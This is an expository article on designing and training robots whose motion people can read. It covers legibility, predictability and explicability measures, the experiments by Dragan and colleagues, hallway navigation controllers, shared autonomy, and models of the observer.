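# Training robots whose behaviour people can read and predict

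## How robots learn behaviour, and what makes behaviour readable

A robot's behaviour is readable when people nearby can tell by watching what it is doing and what it will do next. Roboticists first worked on readability for robots that plan each motion from a model of the scene. Many robots now learn their behaviour from trial and error or from human examples. Their training usually scores only how well they do the task, so whether people can read the resulting behaviour is largely left to chance.

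A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. A robot arm works at a table beside a person. Two cups stand close together in front of the arm, and its task is to pick up the right-hand one. The person knows the arm will take one of the cups, but not which, and wants to reach for the cup the arm leaves.

### How an arm learns to reach

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the standard description, which is a repeating cycle. At each time step the robot observes the *state*: here, the angles and velocities of its joints and the positions of the cups. It carries out an *action*, perhaps a small torque at each motor. The state changes, and a number comes back, the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that picks the actions. In symbols it is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In a learning robot the policy is usually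 a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's parameters. (A real arm sees the cups only through its sensors, which miss things, so in practice the policy works from recent observations and not from the full state.)

Suppose the reward is 1 at the step when the gripper closes on the right-hand cup and 0 at every other step. The *return* adds up the rewards from some step onwards, usually counting later ones for less:

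$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement learning* searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return. The *Q-value*, $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. When the hand is halfway to the right-hand cup, continuing toward it has a higher Q-value than veering left.

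*Imitation learning* replaces the reward with examples. A person steers the arm through the grasp many times, and the simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, adjusts the policy until it gives the demonstrated actions a high probability. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, write the quantity to minimise as

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

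where $a$ is the demonstrated action, $h$ the recent history, $g$ the task and $\theta$ the network's parameters, and the average runs over the demonstrations. The weak spot is that a slightly misaligned grasp takes the arm into situations that no demonstration covered. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from the examples to a reward function that would explain them, and then trains a policy on that reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that this problem is ill-posed, because several different reward functions can make the same policy optimal. The methods also mix: Gao and colleagues describe policies that start from imitation and improve with rewards afterwards.

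### What the task reward leaves out

Suppose the arm can grasp the cup in 20 steps by reaching straight for it, or in 24 steps by swinging out to the right first. The swing would let the person see early which cup the arm is going for. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the return from the start is $0.95^{19} \approx 0.38$ for the straight reach and $0.95^{23} \approx 0.31$ for the swing, so reinforcement learning will favour the straight reach. With $\gamma = 1$, both reaches return 1 and training favours neither. The return does not account for the person in either case. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan calls motion like this purely functional because it reaches the goal and avoids collisions, which is all that a robot working alone needs.

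Imitation is a partial exception. The policy picks up the demonstrators' habits, clear or unclear, but training only compares its actions with theirs and takes no account of what an onlooker concluded. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that familiar motion does not necessarily make a robot's intentions obvious. Some roboticists had hoped that training on human examples would make a robot's motion look familiar and its intentions therefore obvious.

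### Two inferences in opposite directions

Legibility and predictability are two properties of motion based on ideas from psychology. People watching an action infer its goal from the motion, so motion is legible when it makes the goal easy to infer. When people already know the goal, they infer the motion that should come next, so motion is predictable when it matches what they expect.

*Legibility* concerns the inference from motion to goal. A legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out quickly and confidently. Write $\xi$ for the whole trajectory, $\xi_{S \to \xi(t)}$ for the part from the start $S$ up to time $t$, and $G^*$ for the robot's actual goal. The observer's confidence at time $t$ is then $c(t) = P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})$, the probability of the goal given the motion so far. The legibility score averages this over the motion:

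$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T f(t)\, c(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ decreases over time. A common choice is $f(t) = T - t$, where $T$ is the duration of the motion. The weighting matters because the goal is obvious once the robot's hand is on the cup, but by then it is too late to help a person who wanted to reach for the other one. Dragan compares the weight to the discount factor.

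In an invented example, we measure the person's confidence at four moments, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. It might be 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95 on the straight reach, and 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 on the swing. The final values are almost the same, but the weighted average is 0.60 for the straight reach and 0.76 for the swing. The same scoring works whether the probabilities come from a model of the observer or from real people's answers.

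*Predictability* concerns the inference from goal to motion, $P(\xi \mid G)$. A motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it. Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect efficiency, and score a trajectory as $\exp(-C[\xi])$, where $C$ is the cost that the observer thinks the robot is minimising, such as path length. If $C$ happens to agree with the task reward, ordinary training produces predictable motion, but nothing in that training makes them agree.

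*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the distinction with handwriting. Friends who opened a diary would expect its owner's everyday handwriting, not the careful handwriting meant for other readers.

### Why the two pull apart

In an ambiguous scene, the straight path to the right-hand cup begins almost exactly like the straight path to the left-hand one, so people learn little from the expected motion at the start, when information is most useful. To rule out the left-hand cup early, the arm has to move in a way that would be inefficient for reaching it. That motion is usually slightly inefficient for reaching the right-hand cup too, and so slightly unexpected. The problem gets worse when the cups are closer together.

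With only one cup on the table, or with cups at opposite ends, a straight reach is both predictable and legible. When the goal is the middle cup in a row of three, any exaggeration points the reach towards a neighbouring cup, so the most legible reach is also the predictable one.

### Explicability, and a second meaning of "predictability"

Researchers in automated planning, who work on sequences of whole steps more than on the shape of a reach, ask a coarser question. Suppose the arm carries the left-hand cup to the sink and only then comes back for the right-hand one. Each movement may be smooth and clear, and the person may still wonder why on earth it did that. *Explicability* measures how close the robot's whole course of action comes to one that people think it should take. The planning book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines the score of a plan $p$ through its distance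 $D$ from the nearest plan in the set $\mathcal{P}_H$ that the observer expects:

$$E(p) \propto -\min_{p' \in \mathcal{P}_H} D(p, p')$$

The distance can be a difference in cost, or a count of the steps on which the plans disagree.

In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) point out that the three measures make different assumptions about what the observer knows. Legibility assumes that the observer has several possibilities in mind and that the true one is among them. Predictability assumes that the observer has a single, correct idea of the robot. Explicability also assumes a single idea but allows it to be wrong. In their example, an office robot tries to show that it is fetching coffee by setting off in a direction that rules out the mail. The signal works if the manager knows that mail and coffee are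 the only options. If there is also a bin to empty in that direction, the manager learns much less. To address this, they add a hypothesis to the observer's list, roughly "I don't understand this robot", and count behaviour as explicable when the observer gives that hypothesis a low probability.

From here on, "predictability" means that behaviour matches what the observer expects. Much of the planning literature instead uses the word to mean that few continuations remain open, and scores a partly executed plan in proportion to one divided by the number of ways the observer thinks it could finish. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a robot on a grid. If several routes to the goal are equally short, all of them are explicable, but an onlooker cannot tell which one the robot will take. A robot with a protruding arm may take a longer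 route to keep the arm off the wall. After its first move only one route is left, so the plan is predictable in the planners' sense, but anyone who does not know about the arm sees a pointless detour.

### The 2013 experiment

Dragan and colleagues tested the difference between legibility and predictability using a scene much like the two cups, in which a character reaches for one of two objects standing close together. The character was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human actor whose head they cropped out to hide the actor's gaze. For each character, they designed one motion that scored higher on predictability and another that scored higher on legibility. They recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each person took part in only one of the study's two halves.

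In the predictability half, participants saw the character at rest, learned its goal, and drew the path they expected it to take. They then watched both of that character's motions and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched that path. The predictable motion scored 0.8 points higher on average (p < .001). In the legibility half, each participant watched one slowed-down video and stopped it when they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The legible motions averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73 (p = .019), while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Both effects were small, with the choice of motion accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores in each half.

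The averages hide a failure. For HERB, people found the legible motion at least as expected as the supposedly predictable one, and their drawings split between straight lines and curves. The researchers then asked five more people how HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One thought that the hand was big enough to knock over the other object. Another expected HERB to be more careful than a human, and a third thought that it would move one joint at a time. The last two imagined a grasp from above and a push against the other object. HERB was the only physical robot in the study, so this matters more than one bad result out of three would suggest. The cost $C$ was a guess about what people expect, and for a complicated machine they did not agree with the guess or with each other. (The result for the human actor is also shakier than it looks. Dragan and Srinivasa count it as support,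 but the adjusted p-value that they print is 0.28, which would not be significant. It may be a misprint for 0.028.)

The hypothesis was only that such a pair of motions exists, and the evidence for this is good in the case of the dot. Slowed-down videos cannot establish how often the conflict arises or how much it matters to someone standing next to a moving arm.

A second experiment in the 2014 paper tested how much exaggeration is useful. In a scene with two goals, a program that only maximises the legibility score will bend the path away from the other goal without limit. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the cost $C$ at various levels and showed the resulting dot motions to 320 new recruits, 297 of whom gave usable answers. Measured legibility rose until the cap reached 40, then did not improve further at caps up to 320. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a motion.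 They were more confident of the goal at a cap of 40 than at 320 or with the straight path. At 320 they were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal, a possibility the legibility formula leaves out because it divides all the probability among the listed goals.

### Readable motion, readable mechanisms and trust

Behaviour can be readable even if nobody understands how the policy works inside. A network with millions of parameters can produce a reach that any onlooker reads at once, while a short list of rules that an engineer can check line by line can still produce an ambiguous reach straight towards the gap between the cups. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* treats explanations as an alternative to readable behaviour, in which the robot keeps the plan that is best by its own model and gives people the information they need to see why.

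Trust is also distinct from readability. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) describes trust as a person's attitude, which depends on experience, context and how reliable the robot seems. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the robot in a given setting: how far its body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance, by bystanders as well as users. Readable behaviour is one of the paper's three requirements for trustworthiness. The others are physical safety and an accurate impression of what the robot can do. Readability guarantees neither; for example, a robot arm can move as expected and still hit someone too hard.

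People's trust in a robot can rise or fall without any change in how trustworthy it is. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a caregiving study in which one brief encounter with a soft gripper raised people's trust in robots. Reported trust can also differ from behaviour. In another experiment, participants carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it as less reliable. People can also make the opposite error, avoiding a capable robot and never finding out what it can do. Higher trust ratings are therefore weak evidence that a robot has become easier to read. More readable motion should sometimes lower them, because a person who can see early that the arm is about to knock over a cup should rely on it less.

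## Deciding what people need to be able to tell

Legibility and predictability call for different motions in ambiguous scenes, so designers have to choose one before they write a reward or collect demonstrations. They also have to decide which intent the motion should reveal, and to whom. The legibility formula doesn't help with that decision because it works with any list of intents and any observer, so a robot can score well on it while revealing something nobody needed to know.

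### What the person knows, and when they must act

The person at the table with two cups does not know the arm's goal and wants to act early, so they need legible motion. If they had just asked for the right-hand cup, they would learn nothing from a wide swing and might wonder whether something had gone wrong. Predictable motion would suit them better, especially if they were sitting close to the arm. If they only wanted the other cup after the arm had gone, they could look at the table to see which cup was left. Explicability matters when the robot's whole course of action is puzzling.

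Even when the person does not know the goal, the scene may leave nothing to choose, as with cups at opposite ends of the table. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$P(g \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid g)\,P(g)$$

Legible motion raises the left-hand side, and predictable motion raises $P(\xi \mid g)$. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) point out in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that one motion does both when efficient motion toward the true goal would be very unlikely if the robot had any other goal.

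In an invented example, a straight reach has a likelihood of 0.5 if the arm is going for the right-hand cup and 0.4 if it is going for the left-hand one. If both cups are equally likely initially, the straight reach leaves the observer 56% sure of the right-hand cup. A swing with likelihoods of 0.2 for the right-hand cup and 0.02 for the left is less expected, but it leaves the observer 91% sure. If the cups are far apart, the likelihoods for the straight reach could be 0.5 and 0.001, which would leave the observer 99.8% sure, so the arm would have no reason to swing.

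### What legibility gained beside a robot arm

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with HERB, the two-armed robot from the earlier video experiment. HERB reached for a coloured cup and the participant fetched ingredients of the matching colour, so the participant had to work out which cup HERB was reaching for before starting. In one order the two possible cups stood far apart, and in another they stood close together and further from the robot.

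Each participant worked with three kinds of motion, all of the same duration. A standard planner, which searches at random for a collision-free path, produced the functional motion. The predictable motion minimised a cost based on speed, and the legible motion maximised the legibility score.

When the cups stood close together, participants identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups stood far apart, participants did about equally well with both, as Bayes' rule would suggest. In the ambiguous order, they were much slower with functional motion than with either of the others. However, the researchers had generated several functional paths for each scene and kept the least legible, so this result is a bad case and may not be typical of functional motion.

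Total task time was shorter with legible than with predictable motion, but not significantly (p = .27). The videos showed some participants guessing the cup early and then glancing back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion overall, but they did not rate it significantly higher than predictable motion for trust, safety or fluency.

Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more *predictable*, and some called it direct or efficient, though it was neither. The researchers then showed the motions to 16 people online who had no task to do, and these people chose the predictable motion as closer to their expectations about 70% of the time. People who find a motion helpful seem to come to believe that they expected it. Asking participants after a shared task whether the robot moved as expected therefore partly measures how easy the robot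 was to work with.

These findings all come from people who spent a few minutes with an unfamiliar robot. In her thesis, Dragan expects the need for legibility to shrink as people get used to a robot, but not to disappear. People still exaggerate their movements when they work together, even though they know very well how other people move.

### In a hallway, the destination is the wrong intent

With the cups, it is obvious what the motion should reveal. A lot of earlier work applied the same idea to robots that drive among pedestrians by making the robot's *destination* legible. Goyal and colleagues tested whether the destination is what pedestrians need to know.

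The researchers built a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long from room dividers and recruited 45 people from a university. Each participant played a factory inspector, walking back and forth to put stickers on a pad at each end. A Stretch 2, a slim wheeled robot limited to 0.33 m/s, travelled the opposite way, so the two met head-on at every crossing. Each participant made six crossings with each of five controllers.

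The controllers were planners, not learned policies, but the choice of intent is the same for both. Twenty times a second the robot simulated 250 possible courses over the next 3 seconds and scored them by a cost

$$J = a_F J_F + a_L J_L$$

Here $J_F$ covers safety and efficiency, and $J_L$ falls as a modelled pedestrian becomes more confident of the robot's intent, with early confidence counting for more. The controllers differed in what they signalled:

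- **No legibility** leaves out $J_L$.
- **Destination** signals which end of the hallway the robot is heading for.
- **Fixed passing side** places imaginary goals to the left and right of the true end point, picks one at random and steers to make that choice clear.
- **Adaptive passing side** uses the same imaginary goals but keeps updating the choice to whichever side the pedestrian seems less likely to take.
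- **Social Momentum**, an older algorithm, does without imaginary goals. It computes the angular momentum of robot and pedestrian as a pair. The sign gives the side on which they are passing and the size gives how clear this is, so rewarding a larger value strengthens whichever side is already emerging.

Participants filled in questionnaires after each trial, and a motion-capture system recorded how they walked. The researchers computed average acceleration, which is high when a walker keeps changing speed, and the amount of unnecessary turning. They later added *conflict-resolution time*. To measure it, they calculated at each moment how closely the walker and robot would pass if both kept their current velocity. They found when this predicted gap began to stay at 0.8 m or more, and counted the seconds from then until the two were closest. They also estimated the robot's share of the avoidance.

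| Controller | Conflict resolved before closest approach (s) | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 | 0.23 | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive passing side | 1.16 | 0.19 | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed passing side | 1.22 | 0.18 | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility | 0.28 | 0.14 | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 0.09 | 4.62 | 3.09 |

At typical walking speed, 1.63 s means that the person and the robot resolved the conflict when they were roughly 2.3 m apart, compared with 0.4 m with no legibility. Signalling the destination did no better than signalling nothing. All three controllers that signalled the passing side resolved conflicts significantly earlier than those two conditions, and people accelerated less around them. The amount of unnecessary turning did not differ between conditions.

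Bayes' rule explains this. Anyone in a corridor can see which end a robot is heading for, because a robot going to the other end would have no reason to drive that way. The efficient path is already as legible as it can be, so putting extra weight on legibility only makes the robot more likely to hold its line, which may run straight at the pedestrian. Participants complained that this robot ignored where they were. They needed to know which side to walk on, and they couldn't work that out from the robot's destination.

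Fixing the passing side in advance brought only part of the benefit. The fixed controller did about as well as the adaptive one on acceleration and timing, but people rated it less competent and more likely to bump into them than the two controllers that responded to them. Some remarked that it did not adapt to how they walked. A person and a robot partly negotiate which side to pass on, so a robot that announces a side and sticks to it can annoy people even when its intention is clear.

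It is harder to say how much of the gain came from people reading the robot. The two responsive controllers signal a side and accommodate the pedestrian at the same time. The fixed controller is a cleaner test because it chose its side at random. Its meetings ended on the customary side only 51% of the time, against 76% with no legibility, so following custom cannot explain why it did better. But a robot that veers early widens the predicted gap even if nobody understands why it veered. Pedestrians did more than three quarters of the avoiding under every controller, though, so the robot's own swerve probably does not account for the whole gain.

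On the questionnaire, participants' ratings of the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go" did not differ significantly between controllers. Goyal and colleagues added the conflict-resolution measure after this null result, so the timing evidence is exploratory. The statement's wording may partly explain the null result, because it was about where the robot was going, which was obvious in all five conditions. A question about which side the robot would pass on would have been a fairer test.

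### Pedestrians who are not paying attention

In a second study, 45 new participants did the same task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They met only Social Momentum, the adaptive controller, and a controller with no legibility. The first study's participants served as the comparison group.

The distraction worked, as people reported about twice the mental demand and walked more slowly. Their ratings no longer differed between controllers, but they accelerated significantly less around Social Momentum than around the robot with no legibility. Conflicts with Social Momentum ended 2.35 s before closest approach, compared with 0.81 s for the robot with no legibility and 1.78 s for the adaptive controller.

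Goyal and colleagues had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people *more*, but found no evidence for that. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that legible motion keeps some of its benefit when people are busy and barely notice it. The robot was also very slow, which probably made it easier to ignore safely.

### When the thing to reveal is the robot's guess

Sometimes the person knows the goal and the robot does not. In *shared autonomy*, a person with a motor impairment might steer an arm with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. The person can let go of the joystick if the guess is right, but should correct it quickly if it is wrong. When two objects are close together, the person cannot tell from an efficient path whether to let go or correct the robot.

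Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, therefore made the robot's *belief about the user's goal* the intent. They score each possible robot action $a_R$ in state $s$ by

$$\mathcal{L}(a_R) = \log \pi_H(a_R \mid s, \theta^*) - \log \max_{\theta \neq \theta^*} \pi_H(a_R \mid s, \theta)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the goal the robot thinks most likely, and $\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$ is the modelled probability that a person heading for goal $\theta$ would choose action $a$. If someone who wants the tissue is three times as likely to make a movement as someone who wants the cup, the score is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. If both are equally likely to make it, the score is 0. The robot picks the action with the highest $\lambda \mathcal{L} + Q$, where $Q$ rewards getting close to the guessed goal and $\lambda$ is the legibility weight.

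The arm then carries out a blend of the two commands, $\beta a_H + (1-\beta) a_R$, where $a_H$ is the user's command and $a_R$ is the robot's. The user's share $\beta$ stays at 0.6 while the robot's confidence is below 60%, then falls toward 0.2 as the robot becomes more confident and gets nearer the goal. When the user releases the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot toward one of two goals that lay in almost the same direction. The program paused halfway and asked which goal the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with $\lambda = 0$, which is barely better than guessing, 96% with $\lambda = 5$, and 99% with $\lambda = 10$. Their average rating of the collaboration rose from 4.25 out of 10 at $\lambda = 0$ to 7.00 at $\lambda = 5$, but was no higher at $\lambda = 10$ (6.95), and some found the strongest setting too assertive.

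Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With $\lambda = 1$ they put 27% less effort into the joystick than with $\lambda = 0$, but reaching took 12% longer (11.1 s instead of 9.9 s). Their ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. For safety, the researchers did not stop the arm to ask participants what it had inferred, so the evidence that people understood it is indirect.

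The important untested case is a robot that is confident and wrong. Legible motion should make the mistake easier to spot, but in this design the robot also gets more control as its confidence grows. With $\beta$ near 0.2, the user would have to correct the arm with only about a fifth of the control.

### Who is watching, and from where

A sideways swing is clear to someone across the table but much less clear to someone beside the robot. Dragan therefore computes the cost on the path as the observer sees it, which leads the arm to exaggerate in a different direction. If an obstacle hides part of the path, the arm should move efficiently behind it and exaggerate only where the person can see it.

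This is harder with several observers, because a motion that is clear to one may be ambiguous to another. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers the case where each observer sees a different part of the path and the robot may need to hide its goal from some of them. The conflict is milder in an ordinary kitchen or hospital ward, where the person who gave the instruction knows the goal but a passer-by does not. The designer then has to decide whose mistake would matter more.

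### When speech, lights or a display would do better

Motion needs no extra hardware, but it conveys some messages poorly. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people online videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. With no signal, 14% of answers were right. Leaning, crouching and similar body movements raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text on the robot to 88%. The comparison favours words, since phrases like "TURNING LEFT" give the answer, nobody had optimised the body movements, and the videos had no street noise. Trust did not differ significantly between signals, even though their clarity differed so much.

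Lights are better at showing a robot's status than its direction. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared light strips with a small humanoid, mounted on a mobile robot, that spoke and gestured. When the robot was about to turn, 77% of responses were correct with the humanoid and 33% with a sweeping yellow light. A pulsing red light did much better at signalling an error, with 77% of responses correct compared with 91% for the humanoid. Across all messages, 65% of responses were correct online but only 35% at a museum, so percentages from video studies are probably too high.

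People who are looking elsewhere need a sound first. In *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with "Busy" Customers*, Nukala, Sushma and colleagues (2025) had a robot waiter approach 24 people absorbed in a typing game. When it arrived silently, 19 did not notice it. In another round it played a sound, then bowed and turned to bring the correct one of two cups closer to the person. Only 46% took the correct cup, about what guessing would give. When the robot combined speech, a screen and the movement, 96% did. Speech got attention quickly, but people had to remember the instruction, whereas they could read the screen when it suited them. The distracted pedestrians in the hallway did respond to motion, perhaps because that robot was in their way, whereas a waiter's small turn is easy to miss.

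Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that robots communicate mainly through motion, with other cues adding to it rather than making up for confusing behaviour. That seems right for a robot in someone's path, but less so where motion can convey little, as when a robot reaches for the middle cup in a row. Dragan notes that as scenes become more complex, optimising motion for legibility starts to have little advantage over making it predictable.

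### Choosing a criterion

1. Write down the decision the person has to make and the latest moment at which they can usefully make it. In the hallway, this is which side to walk on, a couple of metres before the meeting.
2. List only the intents that would change that decision. If the person is steering the robot, the relevant intent is the robot's belief about their goal.
3. If the person already knows the intent, or can wait until it is obvious, choose predictability. If people and robot have separate, fixed roles and keep their distance, ordinary functional motion may do.
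4. If the person does not know the intent and must act early, check from where they stand whether the efficient motion fits more than one item on the list. If it fits only one, predictable motion is already legible. If it fits several, choose legibility. A robot that meets both kinds of scene can turn legibility on only in the ambiguous ones.
5. If the best intent depends on what the person does, as a passing side does, let the robot update it during the encounter.
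6. Use a sound when the person is not looking, speech or a display when motion cannot separate the intents in time, and a light for a simple status such as a fault. If the intent is still unclear, have the robot give way or ask.

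## Modelling the observer, or asking one

Scoring a robot's legibility requires an estimate, at each moment, of how confident the observer is that the robot is pursuing each possible goal. Training may require millions of these estimates. A designer can get them from a formula, from a network trained to imitate an observer, or from a person who watches the robot. The formula requires by far the fewest resources, and much of the published work on the other two methods also relies on a formula.

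### From efficiency to a probability

Suppose the observer has watched the robot move from its start $S$ to a point $Q$. (This $Q$ is a position and has nothing to do with Q-values.) By Bayes' rule, their confidence that the robot is heading for goal $g$ is proportional to $P(\xi_{S \to Q} \mid g)\,P(g)$. The prior $P(g)$ is what the observer believed before the robot moved. For the other factor, Dragan and Srinivasa treat the predictability score as a probability, so that every extra unit of cost makes a complete path less likely by the same factor:

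$$P(\xi \mid g) \propto \exp(-b\,C[\xi])$$

The number $b$ sets how sharply the observer reasons. At $b = 0$ every path is equally likely and the observer learns nothing from watching, while at a high $b$ even a small detour rules a goal out. (Dragan and Srinivasa have no separate $b$, which amounts to folding it into $C$.)

The observer has seen only the first part of a path. Its probability is the total for all paths to $g$ that begin this way, divided by the total for all paths to $g$:

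$$P(\xi_{S \to Q} \mid g) = \frac{\exp(-b\,C[\xi_{S \to Q}]) \int \exp(-b\,C[\xi_{Q \to g}])}{\int \exp(-b\,C[\xi_{S \to g}])}$$

Nobody wants to add up every possible path, so Dragan and Srinivasa replace each integral with a constant times the term for the cheapest path. The constant is the same everywhere if the cost is quadratic, and for other costs this is an approximation. Write $V_g(x)$ for the cost of the cheapest path from $x$ to $g$. The cost already spent, $C[\xi_{S \to Q}]$, is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels when we scale the probabilities to add up to 1. That leaves

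$$P(g \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(g)\,\exp\left(-b\,[V_g(Q) - V_g(S)]\right)$$

The term in brackets compares the remaining cost of reaching a goal with the cost of reaching it from the start. A goal becomes more probable when the robot has made more progress toward it than toward the alternatives.

Take the two cups again, with the hand starting at (0, 0), the right-hand cup at (3, 10) and the left-hand cup at (−3, 10). Let the cost be path length, so that $V_g$ is simply the remaining straight-line distance. Both cups are 10.44 units away at the start. After 3 units of a straight reach for the right-hand cup, the hand is at (0.86, 2.87), which is 7.44 from the right-hand cup and 8.11 from the left. With equal priors and $b = 1$, the observer's confidence in the right-hand cup is

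$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(8.11 - 7.44)}} \approx 66\%$$

If the hand goes through (2, 2.5) instead, the distances are 7.57 and 9.01, and the confidence rises to 81%. The whole path is 10.77 units, about 3% longer than the straight one.

| Observer's sharpness $b$ | Straight reach | Detour through (2, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 67% |
| 1 | 66% | 81% |
| 2 | 79% | 95% |

So a small detour helps a lot, but how much depends on $b$, which describes the person rather than the robot. $b$ also depends on the units. If we measured the same table in units ten times smaller, we would have to divide $b$ by ten to get the same answers, so a designer can't simply copy $b$ from somebody else's experiment.

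The prior matters just as much. If the arm has taken the left-hand cup four times out of five this morning, the person starts by giving the right-hand cup a 20% chance. With $b = 1$, the straight reach raises that to only 33%, and the detour to 52%. A robot that assumes equal priors would expect the observer to be fairly sure after the detour, when the real observer's estimate is still close to 50%.

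### When the observer expects something else

Because the cost of the motion so far cancels out, the formula ignores how strangely the robot has already behaved. If the hand moves 20 units sideways to (20, 0), twice as far as the cups are from the start, the formula gives the right-hand cup a probability of 99.5%. A real person would probably conclude that the arm was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore had to cap the cost in their experiments, and they say that the cap keeps the robot away from motions where the model fails but does not fix the model.

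A wrong cost $C$ causes problems even on ordinary paths. Someone who expects HERB to move one joint at a time, as one person did, might measure the remaining effort as sideways distance plus forward distance. For them, the same straight reach to (0.86, 2.87) already gives the right-hand cup a probability of 85%, again with $b = 1$. A robot that assumed straight-line distance would make a detour that this person didn't need.

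Obstacles make the problem worse. If people expect the robot to keep clear of a vase, then $C$ should include the clearance, but a program that maximises legibility may steer closer to the vase than anyone expects, because passing on that side makes the robot's goal easier to distinguish. The kind of body also matters, since legible motion helped people less in the 2013 experiment when the character was a human. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that we have such firm expectations of human movement that even slight oddness lowers our confidence, and they would exaggerate a human-like character's motion less.

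One obvious remedy is for the robot to learn $C$ from motions that the observer demonstrates, using inverse reinforcement learning, although in 2014 this was still an open problem for arms with many joints. The other is for people to learn the robot's $C$ by watching it for a while. Dragan and Srinivasa report preliminary results in which familiarity helped when the robot moved smoothly and directly, but had severe limits, especially for less natural costs. Either way, the right $C$ changes over time, because people's expectations of a robot will change as they work beside it every day.

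The formula also requires $V_g$ for every goal. With a simple cost function and no obstacles, $V_g$ has an exact expression and can be computed in real time, even for a whole arm. With obstacles and many joints, it has to be approximated. A crude approximation may be good enough, because it only has to preserve the differences between goals that the observer's guess depends on.

### When the observer sees something else

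A sideways detour works worst for an observer who sits level with the table and far out to one side, so that one cup is behind the other. If we drop the sideways coordinate from the example, the hand is always equally far from both goals, so the 81% falls to 50% for any value of $b$.

*Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) applies the remedy Dragan describes by measuring cost on the path as the observer sees it. The new cost is $\bar{C}(\xi) = C(T(\xi))$, where $T$ projects the path onto the observer's flat image, and the rest of the derivation stays the same. To an observer seated low and to the side, the farther of two bottles appears slightly higher in the image, so the arm signals that it is reaching for that bottle by exaggerating its motion upwards.

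The researchers tested this online with videos, always comparing motions of equal cost. When the robot was a dot seen from the side, the corrected path was more legible (196 usable answers, p = .040). However, scores for both paths fell near the end, when the dot came down toward the bottle, and several people wrote that it seemed to be changing its mind. With a simulated arm and two viewpoints, the correction raised correct guesses from 20% to 44%, a large relative gain but still a poor result. The paper's illustrations show two bottles, and if the test also had only two, random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, more often than people were with either motion. The researchers concede that arm motion alone may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest adding head and torso movements.

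When the robot is out of sight, the model also tracks a range of possible positions, based on where the robot disappeared and how long ago. In one test, a large screen hid the middle of the dot's route, apart from a small window. The corrected path went through the window, but the ordinary legible path missed it. Among 94 people, those shown the corrected path were more sure of the goal while the dot was behind the screen. The two groups were about equally sure before it disappeared and after it came out.

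All this assumes that the robot knows where the person is. It also assumes people judge depth from a flat image, but in a real room they can also use both eyes, shadows and the angle of the robot's base. The flat-image model therefore probably overstates how much a badly placed observer misses.

### Training a network to stand in for the observer

If nobody can write down the right $C$, one could collect judgements and train a network to find the pattern in them. One reason to try this is that when experts set legibility values by hand, the values tend to be subjective and inconsistent, and the work becomes infeasible in complex problems (*Automate Legibility through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

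*SLOT-V* (2022) models the observer with supervised learning. It trains a network to predict how legible a robot's trajectories are from labelled examples, the same format researchers already use when they test legible motion on people. The labels came from existing legibility formulas rather than from people, so the experiment shows that such a network can represent what the formulas compute. It doesn't show whether the network would learn anything better from human answers, which was the reason for wanting a network.

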